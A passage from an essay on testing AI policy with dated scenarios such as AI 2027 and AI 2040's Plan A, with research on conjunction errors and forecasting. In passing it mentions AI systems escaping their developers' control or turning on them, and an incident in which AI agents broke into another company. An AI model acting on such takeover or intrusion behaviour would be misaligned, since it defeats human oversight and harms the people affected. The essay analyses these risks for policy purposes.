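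A sceptic could answer with a story about institutions that gives dates. In 2027, say, an AI system reads X-rays better than most radiologists. Hospitals test it on their own patients throughout 2028, and insurers keep requiring a radiologist's signature until 2031. By 2033 each radiologist checks twice as many scans, but hospitals employ as many radiologists as before because doctors order more scans. The story is duller than AI 2027 but just as easy to check. If insurers dropped the signature requirement in 2028, for example, readers would know where the sceptic had gone wrong.

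## How can a scenario be used to test a policy?

Anyone who recommends a policy for advanced AI is also making claims about the future, because the policy only works if companies and governments respond to it in a certain way. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the person proposing the policy can check those claims by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If that is hard, the policy probably has a problem its supporters haven't noticed.

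A small policy is enough to show how this works. Kokotajlo's suggestions for policymakers, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise them, include a limit on how AI companies use their computing power, such as 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research. A cap like that would slow down the kind of research that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Scrutinising it might go as follows, with invented responses from the companies and the president:

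1. State the policy exactly. From 1 October 2027, no American AI company may use more than 20 percent of its computing power for research.
2. Place it in a dated world. In AI 2027's version of that month, OpenBrain has Agent-4, and the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. Suppose OpenBrain has been using 60 percent of its computing power for research.
3. Ask what each actor does next. OpenBrain's research now has a third of the computing power it had. Kokotajlo's rough guess, which he gave in an interview with Lawfare, is that research with ten times less computing power goes about three times slower. With a third of the computing power, it would go about 1.7 times slower. If DeepCent keeps up OpenBrain's old pace, it catches up in about five months.
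4. Ask whether anyone is ignoring their own interests. OpenBrain could sell computing power to a subsidiary that does research, and count the subsidiary as a customer. The president doesn't want to lose the lead to China, and could give OpenBrain a waiver.
5. Revise the policy. It now needs auditors, a definition of "customer" and an agreement with China to apply the same cap.

For step 4, the AI Futures Project recommends asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. People may fail to act in their own interests because they lack information or can't coordinate, but then the author should say so in the story. One reader objected that the test is useless for leaders like Donald Trump, who in the reader's view often act out of ego or on a whim. An author can include such a leader, but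 should then check whether the policy still works when the leader is in a bad mood.

### What goes wrong when people write the story

Writing a scenario can show that a proposal contains no actual policy. AI Futures Project gives the example of a call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI, which few people would oppose. To write a scenario in which this happens, an advocate has to decide which countries take part, how they vote, and what happens when one of them loses a vote and wants to leave.

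Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. One is to retrain people who lose their jobs to AGI, because workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines mostly found new ones. Those machines couldn't also do the workers' new jobs, but AGI may be able to. If the office workers in a dated story retrain for manual or personal work, the author has to estimate how many such jobs there are and how long AI researchers will take to build robots that can do the manual ones. Retraining might keep a worker employed for a few years.

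A goal can also sound complete when nobody has thought about what comes after it. Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI. Gwern Branwen, whom AI Futures Project quotes, asks what the winner would do in the year before China catches up. The winner could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence or enjoy the economic growth. Each choice leads to a different future, and a president can't choose between them based only on the goal of winning the race.

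Scenario writers are especially prone to optimistic assumptions about treaties. Countries that were racing towards AGI before they signed still have reasons to race afterwards, so the writer should expect them to look for ways to cheat. AI Futures Project suggests deliberately breaking a scenario's assumptions by asking what would happen if, for example, alignment were much harder than expected or the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator.

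The group found an inconsistency in its own work this way. In an early version of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that neither country would have a good way to check whether the other had paused, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist yet. They added an earlier episode to the story, a crash programme to develop that technology called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". This also changed what they wanted governments to do now. The computing cap would have the same problem at step 5, since an agreement with China to limit research would achieve little if nobody could measure the research.

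### Does liability law miss the main problem?

The most contentious example is a law that would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. AI Futures Project applies it to October in AI 2027, when OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and let DeepCent take the lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that decision, because a company that loses control of a superintelligence won't survive to pay damages, and falling behind China is a more urgent problem than being sued.

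A supporter of liability could reply that AI 2027 is implausible and that criminals misusing AI are the bigger danger, in which case courts would still exist to enforce the law. The supporter could also say that liability was only meant to solve part of the problem. AI Futures Project accepts both replies. For a policy with a modest aim, it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the author had to contrive the plot to make the policy matter.

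The example is also a little unfair as a test of liability, because the story should start when the policy does, and it starts later. A law passed in 2025 would have had two years to affect OpenBrain before the crisis. OpenBrain's insurers might have demanded better security, which might have stopped China from stealing Agent-2.

AI Futures Project acknowledges that one good story isn't enough to justify a policy. It compares the story to the blueprint a construction firm submits with a bid. The customer shouldn't hire a firm just because it has a blueprint, but can reasonably turn away one that doesn't. The group also lists some drawbacks of scenarios. A busy official can read a list of principles much faster, readers can't tell which details matter, and authors may become too confident in a future because they have described it so thoroughly.

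### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is AI Futures Project's attempt to put its own policy through this test. The authors think people rarely test policies this way because testing a policy they like might expose embarrassing problems, and testing a rival's is a lot of work for little gain.

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates debate five plans. Kokotajlo described them to Lawfare from fastest to slowest:

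| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D (the default) | Lets its companies race as fast as they can |
| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and in the open |
| S | Makes a deal to shut down the development of more advanced AI |

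Kokotajlo estimates the American lead at only about six months, so Plan C can't gain much time. He admits that the table leaves out some options, such as the United States slowing down by itself and hoping that China follows.

The winner of the election chooses Plan A, and the two countries make their deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. From then on, companies do all new AI research and training in data centres with inspectors from several countries, and they publish everything they do there. Customers' requests go to separate data centres, where the connections between chips are too slow for efficient training. Because nobody can keep a discovery secret, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause development when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and they use that AI to work on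 alignment. They build superintelligence in 2040.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, even during the slowdown the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a payment that the government funds from the growth.

The deal depends on knowing where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, reports that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide easily, and the manufacturers have records of who bought the others. The team assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 percent and uses them to build a dangerous AI in secret, and calculates that this would take more than a decade. The pause can't last for ever, partly for this reason and partly because arms-control agreements tend to collapse. New START,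 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and by Alexander's count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

If Plan A collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had tried it. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls this "dry tinder". The countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, and might have 100 times as much computing power by the time the deal broke down. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, AI research would then go about ten times faster. A step from automated research to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about five weeks.

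To prevent this, the authors give both countries a switch that can destroy the new data centres, an arrangement they call mutually assured compute destruction. If either country thinks the other has started racing again, it can cut both back to roughly the computing power they had in 2029. Someone could sabotage the switches, so Kokotajlo also suggests a cruder option. The United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each country's army could easily reach the other's data centres.

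### Which parts are predictions?

AI Futures Project says that Plan A is "primarily a recommendation", but that the effects it describes are predictions. The group doesn't expect the deal to happen, but expects something like the rest of the story to follow if it does. Alexander explains that the writers chose to make the United States wise, while every other country has to behave believably and tries to thwart the Americans when that is in its interest. China's agreement is therefore meant to be plausible.

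The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. The chance that governments adopt Plan A and avoid catastrophe is therefore roughly 4 to 17 percent. Those odds are not a reason against recommending it, just as a doctor's advice can be good even if the patient is unlikely to take it. The recommendation depends on whether 15 percent is lower than the risk under the other plans, and Kokotajlo thinks it is.

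It isn't always clear, though, which parts of a scenario are predictions and which are assumptions. The countries that join the deal form a body called the Consortium, which makes a series of sensible decisions during the 2030s. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a detailed critique, asks whether the authors predict that a body dominated by powerful governments would decide wisely, or only hope so. If they predict it, the story is evidence for Plan A, however weak, but if they assume it, they have only shown that the plan works when the people in charge keep making good choices.

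### Would leaders agree to it, and keep to it?

Reed, a columnist at Semafor, wrote that Plan A "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics, greed and their own interests. He suggested its hopeful message might be more persuasive than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis and that he hoped people with more political skill would turn it into something compelling.

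That reply doesn't answer the complaint about leaders. A better answer is that anyone testing a policy has to assume somebody adopts it. But Plan A also requires the United States to keep choosing well from 2029 to 2040, through at least two more presidential elections, and any new president could abandon the deal. Plan A attributes this political will partly to trustworthy AI advisers that help voters and politicians see which policies would work.

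The leaders' interests are also harder to reconcile than the story suggests. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these concessions would make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections wouldn't help, because the two sides would be arguing about who benefits. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity, and may not see being eight months behind in AI as a threat. One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but replied that the United States would have more reason to sign if it were in danger of losing its lead.

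Kokotajlo accepts that the deal requires the leading country to hold back, but argues that superintelligence would threaten the country that has it. He told Rodriguez that a country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, but that its AI systems would more likely than not turn on it under current conditions. He also thinks many Americans have a reason to want the deal because superintelligence could end American democracy. A president who expects to lose control of superintelligence should want the deal badly, though one who expects to keep control might still refuse. Readers can't learn from the story which expectation is right, and their view of the deal will depend heavily on that.

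The critique's strongest objection is about compliance. In one episode of *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. The deal contains detailed rules for exposing and destroying computing power but no procedure for settling disputes before they escalate this far. A government might well hesitate to let its main rival switch off a growing part of its economy under such a deal.

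A country might also be tempted to use the switches for other reasons. China, for example, might gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. And while radar can detect an incoming missile, a government that suspects a secret AI project may have to rely on experts who disagree. The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that even a loosely organised deal would be better than the present situation.

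Critics also worry about surveillance. *Is it Actually a Deal?* says Plan A limits computing power with guaranteed privacy to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, but allows up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without that guarantee. The author replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that plans B, C and D would be worse for privacy because fewer companies would control AI. But another commenter pointed out that for any plan to share power, governments could choose a nearly identical one in which they keep it. This objection applies the authors' own equilibrium test to Plan A, and the author's reply doesn't explain why governments would choose the version with more privacy.

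### What changed after publication

Readers found problems that the authors missed or underestimated. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this may be one of his regrets. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which depends heavily on it. If he is right, DeepCent would take longer than five months to catch up in the computing cap example.

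A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement noticed another gap in the story. Both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, but neither promises to nationalize the unpopular AI companies. American law might allow it, and proposing it could win votes. Government ownership would change the rest of the plan, which relies on competition among many private companies.

According to Lawfare's host, Kevin Frazier, Kokotajlo also revised his odds after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He raised Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut Plan D from 30 to 20.

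Kokotajlo hopes the next step will be war games in which someone is assigned to defeat the plan. His example is a game the Japanese navy played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans had his fleet waiting to the north and badly damaged the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed this result because the Americans weren't supposed to know the attack was coming. In the actual battle, the Americans did know, and their fleet was waiting. So even a good test can fail to improve a plan if the planners explain away the result.

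### One policy in three futures

Scenario scrutiny tests one plan in one future at a time. A plan can pass because it is good or because the chosen future happens to suit it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that Plan A gives too little space to a world where AI's ability to improve itself stalls or slows down. In that world, the United States might have accepted the deal's drawbacks to prevent an intelligence explosion that was never going to happen. The AI Futures Project agrees that policies should also work in other plausible worlds, and gives this as one reason for writing several scenarios.

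The computing cap would have different effects in two futures from the foresight teams. In the Bright Winter ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, progress stalls, and large companies might use less than 20 percent of their computing power for research anyway. But a start-up with no customers would have to leave four-fifths of its chips idle, so the cap would mostly hurt those looking for a new approach. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, where cheap open-weight models are widespread, the cap wouldn't affect an attacker who already has a model, and it could leave more of the market to Chinese suppliers.

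To enforce the cap, the government would also have to make companies report how they use their computing power. It is worth testing that requirement separately:

| Future | The 20 percent cap | The reporting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Slows OpenBrain until it gets a waiver or DeepCent catches up | Shows officials how much computing power goes to AI research |
| Plateau (Bright Winter) | Hardly affects large companies but cripples start-ups | Shows that research is shrinking, so a cap isn't needed |
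| Open Frontier | Doesn't stop attackers | Misses most of the people using the models |

Reporting is useful in two of the futures and does little harm in the third. The cap makes sense only in AI 2027, and even there it needs an exemption for small companies and some arrangement with China. Someone who had tested the cap only against AI 2027 would probably have overlooked the small companies.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish policies that are robust across scenarios, such as hiring government experts who can evaluate AI systems, from timeline-contingent policies, which make sense only if AI develops at a certain speed. They want planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of relying on a single date. The report reviews other people's work and contains no new experiments. The researchers used language models for drafting and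 had to correct mistakes, including references to papers that did not exist.

People often argue for acting early because being unprepared for transformative AI would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but point out that it can justify almost any expense. Badly designed rules also do harm that is easy to overlook, such as when they are so strict that nobody starts the research. The start-ups in Plateau are an example.

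### When should a government change course?

A policy like the cap could be prepared now and applied only if the world starts to look like AI 2027. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

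Different kinds of policy should respond to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before companies sell it, because a system that can help design a dangerous virus is already a threat in the laboratory. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments have to set up the retraining programmes and unemployment insurance years earlier.

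Both triggers would be hard to observe now. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Only the AI companies know how much of their research AI is doing, and they have reasons not to disclose it. The reporting requirement would help here if it also covered the work AI systems do.

Timing is another difficulty. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to an AI that is better at research than any human in about six months. Congress would have little chance of debating and passing the cap in that time, so it would have to pass the law beforehand and write the trigger into it.

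Sarma and colleagues warn against making such triggers automatic because people disagree about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy. But that history also supports automatic triggers, since it shows how easily governments can do nothing when AI crosses a threshold. The law could instead require the president to decide within 30 days of the trigger whether to impose the cap, and to publish the reasons, though the president could still make a bad decision.

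## Do scenarios improve judgement or distort it?

A story can become more believable and less likely at the same time. Take two claims about 2030. In the first, a treaty limiting AI collapses. In the second, China hides a data centre from inspectors and the treaty collapses. The second sounds more convincing because it includes a reason, but it can't be more likely, since the treaty also collapses in every future where the second claim comes true. For any events A and B:

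P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Under the conjunction rule, no detail an author adds can make the whole scenario more likely. Twenty steps that are each 90 percent likely, given the steps before them, have a joint probability of 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. At 95 percent per step the result is 36 percent, and at 80 percent it is about 1 percent, so small disagreements about each step can add up to a large disagreement about the whole scenario.

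The story's ending can be much more likely than the full story, which has a 12 percent chance. Suppose the ending is that AI systems take over AI research before 2030, and the story needs only five of its twenty steps to get there. The other fifteen are details, such as which company is ahead or what kind of contract the Pentagon signs. If those details don't affect the five steps, the ending has a chance of at least 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Other routes to the same ending that don't depend on those five steps would raise that chance further.

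An author who makes that defence, though, has to say which steps matter. AI 2027's race ending would probably not change much under a different president, but it would change completely if Agent-4 had the goals OpenBrain intended.

### Why a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the conjunction rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone got it right.

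Another of their problems is closer to a scenario because one fact helps to explain the other. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In a second version, the two facts were about two unrelated men, and only 29 percent made the mistake. Adding a fact therefore led to more mistakes when it seemed to explain the heart attack.

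In 1982 the same researchers tried this with predictions about the following year. They asked 245 students, and then 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most of the conference group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw a question either with or without a possible cause. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means):

| Group | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
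|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30 percent: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30 percent: 0.36% |

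Professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations as more than three times as likely as a break from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an outcome would be if its cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the whole story. A Soviet invasion could well have ended diplomatic relations, but the estimate also had to account for the chance that no invasion would happen.

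The forecasters have a partial defence. No individual saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have thought of a danger the others overlooked. If so, the scenario corrected a failure of imagination, and it was reasonable for them to raise their estimates. But this can't explain the heart-attack problem, where each student compared the two statements directly. A misunderstanding of the word "probable" doesn't fully explain the mistake either. In a hypothetical bet on the rolls of a coloured die, 63 percent of 59 people preferred a particular sequence of six rolls to the first five rolls of the same sequence, although anyone who won the longer bet would also have won the shorter one.

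The same habit makes plans look safer than they are. A plan that needs twenty steps to succeed, each 90 percent likely, fails 88 percent of the time. Its most likely single failure, at the first step, has a 10 percent chance, which is still lower than the plan's 12 percent chance of success. A story about any one failure will therefore seem less likely than the story in which everything works. A reader of a normative scenario such as Plan A sees one coherent way for the deal to hold but has to imagine many of the ways it could break.

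### Imagining an event and splitting it up

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even when no cause is given. In the first of two experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Students were more likely to predict a victory for the candidate they had imagined winning. Carroll's explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

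Psychologists call it the simulation heuristic when people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it unfolding. AI Futures Project warns scenario writers about this in a footnote, because an author who has spent months on one future can picture it much more easily than the futures nobody wrote. Imagining an event can also affect what people do. Gregory and colleagues found in 1982 that homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later given the chance.

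Splitting an event into parts has a similar effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which treats a judged probability as a comparison of how much evidence comes to mind on each side:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support a person finds for A. Suppose an official finds 2 units of support for "the treaty collapses" and 3 for "the treaty holds", so gives collapse a 40 percent chance. A colleague then divides collapse into "China cheats", "a new American president withdraws" and "something else goes wrong". Considering these separately, the official finds 1.5, 1.5 and 1 units of support. Support for collapse has doubled to 4, so the official now gives it a 57 percent chance, despite having no new evidence.

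### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years, and gave some of them a scenario exercise. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes the version Tetlock ran around the time of Quebec's independence referendum, about whether Canada would break up. The experts' first probabilities added up to 100 percent, as they should. Tetlock then divided the question into more specific futures, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and bitterness between the two sides. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 158 percent on average.

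The exercise did the most harm to the people who usually forecast best. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes were normally more accurate, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 209 percent. When they adjusted the numbers to total 100 percent, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. The economist Bryan Caplan, who also reviewed the book in *Mind Wide Open*, adds that the foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most vulnerable. In his view, the hedgehogs avoided embarrassment because they dismissed the strange possibilities.

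Probabilities that add up to 158 percent are wrong whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because Canada stayed together and any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to make forecasts worse. Tetlock's only other topic was the Japanese economy. Two topics can't show what would happen if experts imagined a dramatic event that then occurred, which is the case scenario planners care about most.

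### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

Supporters of scenario planning say it makes people less sure of their favourite forecast. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on this and related effects and found only three, all with students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

In a 1993 study, Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios. If a manager is overconfident, going from "18 to 22 percent of the market" to "14 to 26 percent" is an improvement. But Schoemaker had no control group, so any long discussion might have had the same effect. Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group in 1996 and found the opposite. After reading one or more scenarios,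 their psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate over the next five decades.

The third experiment was about framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented in another way. For example, a manager might accept a plan that saves 70 of 100 jobs but reject one that cuts 30. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias among 252 graduate management students. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though the students judged that quality themselves.

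Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops with transport professionals, including executives, owners of freight companies and government planners. Each workshop was hosted by an American transport agency that wanted advice on real investments, such as roads, railways and ports, for the next 30 years. A few days beforehand, each expert said which projects the agency should fund and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. The experts discussed their own scenario in the morning and heard about the others after lunch.

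In the first workshop, scenarios led experts to change their advice or their confidence in 55 percent of 343 judgements, and the share of judgements in favour of funding a project fell from 80 to 73 percent. In the second, at an ocean port, experts changed about 70 percent of 285 judgements, but their average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. After considering several scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways of making an investment.

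That preference for flexibility is probably the best evidence of a practical benefit, since it comes from experts advising on real projects. Again there was no control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

In the morning, after working with a single scenario, experts became more favourable to projects that were useful in it and less favourable to the others. Their advice on a new railway, for example, depended partly on which scenario the researchers had happened to assign them. Working with the other scenarios in the afternoon could correct this, but someone who reads only one AI scenario doesn't get that correction.

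### Forecasting tournaments and company profits

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested whether training made forecasts of real events more accurate, which experiments that measure confidence don't show. In the first year, starting in September 2011, they randomly assigned almost 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures and use decision trees, but also to avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

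The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for a completely wrong one. These are the averages for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, middle two weeks | In a team, first week | In a team, middle two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
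| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Overall, probability training worked best, followed by scenario training and then no training. Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least news, and made no visible difference in the middle two weeks. We can't credit stories with the whole gain, because the course also warned people about the errors that Tetlock's experts had made. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

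Evidence from companies is weaker. A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning, perhaps because they can afford it. Individual cases are weaker evidence still. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that the delivery company UPS decided to invest in shops because of a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market, but nobody can know whether it would have done so without the scenario.

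These experiments are all more than ten years old and mostly cover business and ordinary geopolitics. Assessments have not become much more favourable since. The book *Scenario Thinking* challenges the method's usefulness for strategic management, and in October 2026 Abdelwahed and colleagues, whose own program generates scenarios, described the evidence that scenario planning counters bias as "mixed".

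### Does AI 2027 make one future look inevitable?

Saffron Huang, who researches the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, thinks AI 2027 misleads people. Shortly after its release, she wrote that its authors advertised their forecasting credentials and then presented their research as a very specific story. She thought this made the near-term events look "basically inevitable", especially to readers who hadn't thought much about AI. The authors did say they hoped the scenario would not happen, but they said so in a footnote inside an information box.

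Huang expanded on this criticism in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica Dai of the online magazine Reboot. She found it hard to tell which claims rested on which research, because each step followed so smoothly from the last. She also disliked seeing a precise line on a chart and then being told that the uncertainty was enormous, a complaint similar to titotal's. Most of all, she wanted the scenario to show where people could still change the outcome. A friend of hers who works in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

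Dai compared the story to school debating. Her team would argue, with a source for each step, that everyone would die if a law didn't pass, and the other team would argue just as carefully that everyone would die if it did. Both conclusions were absurd. This illustrates the conjunction problem, because a source for each step doesn't show that all the steps will happen.

Kokotajlo replied to Huang that recommendations would come later, and would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. Huang asked why the team hadn't waited and published both together. *AI 2040* supplied the recommendations more than a year after *AI 2027*. In his interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo accepted that some readers took the story as more certain than he intended, though he thought most had not. He described the future as a branching tree, with *AI 2027* as one path through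 it. He hoped more scenarios would remove the illusion of certainty, and planned two more endings that would branch off earlier than the existing ones.

Earlier branches answer Huang better than the two original endings do. A reader can try both endings and still think that the events before they split in October 2027 were fixed, and those are the events Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Statements about uncertainty may not help much either, just as calling a story fiction made little difference to Green and Brock's readers.

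More branches could also create a new distortion. Since sceptics have written few dated scenarios, someone who reads everything available will find many specific routes to an intelligence explosion and few to a decade of slow adoption. According to support theory, this imbalance alone would make the explosion seem more likely, even if every scenario came with a disclaimer.

None of this shows that AI 2027's readers ended up with worse beliefs. Someone who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research was like the forecasters who hadn't thought of Poland, and may have been right to change their mind. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people for their probabilities, give some of them AI 2027, some an equally detailed story of slow progress and some a plain list of the arguments, and then ask again. If the first group changed their probabilities much more than the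 people who read only the arguments, the extra change would come from the story itself.

### Keeping the story and the probability apart

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. But they objected to using a scenario as the main way of estimating that probability.

The simplest precaution is to write down a probability for the broad outcome before reading or writing the story. Tetlock's experts gave consistent probabilities until they began the exercise, so the first estimate is worth keeping. People also break the conjunction rule much less often when they think in counts, so it helps to ask, for example, how many out of 100 similar treaties would collapse.

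An author should also give probabilities outside the story. AI Futures Project points out that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a scenario. A short list beside the story can instead give a probability for each important event and note which events the ending depends on. Probability training suggests starting from similar past cases, so for the treaty, an author would look at how long earlier arms-control agreements lasted before thinking about the characters in this one.

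Writing a rival scenario is another promising remedy, though the support for it is indirect. Mellers and colleagues list deliberately considering contradictory evidence among the promising ways to improve probability estimates. Writing a scenario that ends differently from the first makes an author look for such evidence. A second scenario that reaches the same ending by another route would only add support for the first.

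Suppose that before reading AI 2027, a reader writes down a 25 percent chance that AI will take over AI research before 2030. Afterwards she lists three separate ways it could happen. An American company could get there well ahead of everyone else (25 percent), a Chinese project could do so (10 percent), or several developers could get there at about the same time (5 percent). These add up to 40 percent. She then writes a rival story in which it doesn't happen, and divides that outcome up in the same way. Experiments could take too much computing power (45 percent), governments could slow development down (25 percent), or a war or chip shortage could interrupt it (20 percent). These add up to 90 percent, which brings her total to 130 percent.

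After she scales her estimates back to total 100 percent, the chance of AI taking over is about 31 percent. She shouldn't just adopt that number, because Tetlock's foxes made the same kind of adjustment and still forecast worse than usual. She should check whether her list includes anything she hadn't considered when she made her first estimate of 25 percent. If she had never thought about the Chinese project, she has a reason to go higher. If she already had all three routes in mind, she should keep her first estimate.

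## How accurate have AI scenarios been so far?

Readers can now check parts of the best-known AI scenarios against what happened. *What 2026 looks like* covers a period that is almost over, and *AI 2027* has been public for more than a year and a half. Both got a lot right, though how much depends on the scoring method.

A single verdict on a whole scenario isn't very informative, because scenarios mix bold guesses with things that were already happening. It is better to split a passage into separate claims and mark which ones would have surprised a well-informed reader at the time. A scenario can also be right that something will happen but wrong about when or how much, so whether it happens should be graded separately from its date and size. The last step is to compare each claim with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing changes.

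The mid-2025 entry in AI 2027 is a good example. The outcomes below come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. SWE-bench Verified tests AI models on fixing problems in real software.

| Claim (April 2025) | Surprising then? | Direction | Date or quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants | No | Right | On time: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July |
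| The assistants struggle to win many users | A little | Right | The authors gave no number |
| Coding agents make substantial changes on their own | Yes | Right | On time, though few people instructed them through Slack or Teams |
| The best SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72 to 85 percent | Yes | Right | Much too high: 74.5 percent |

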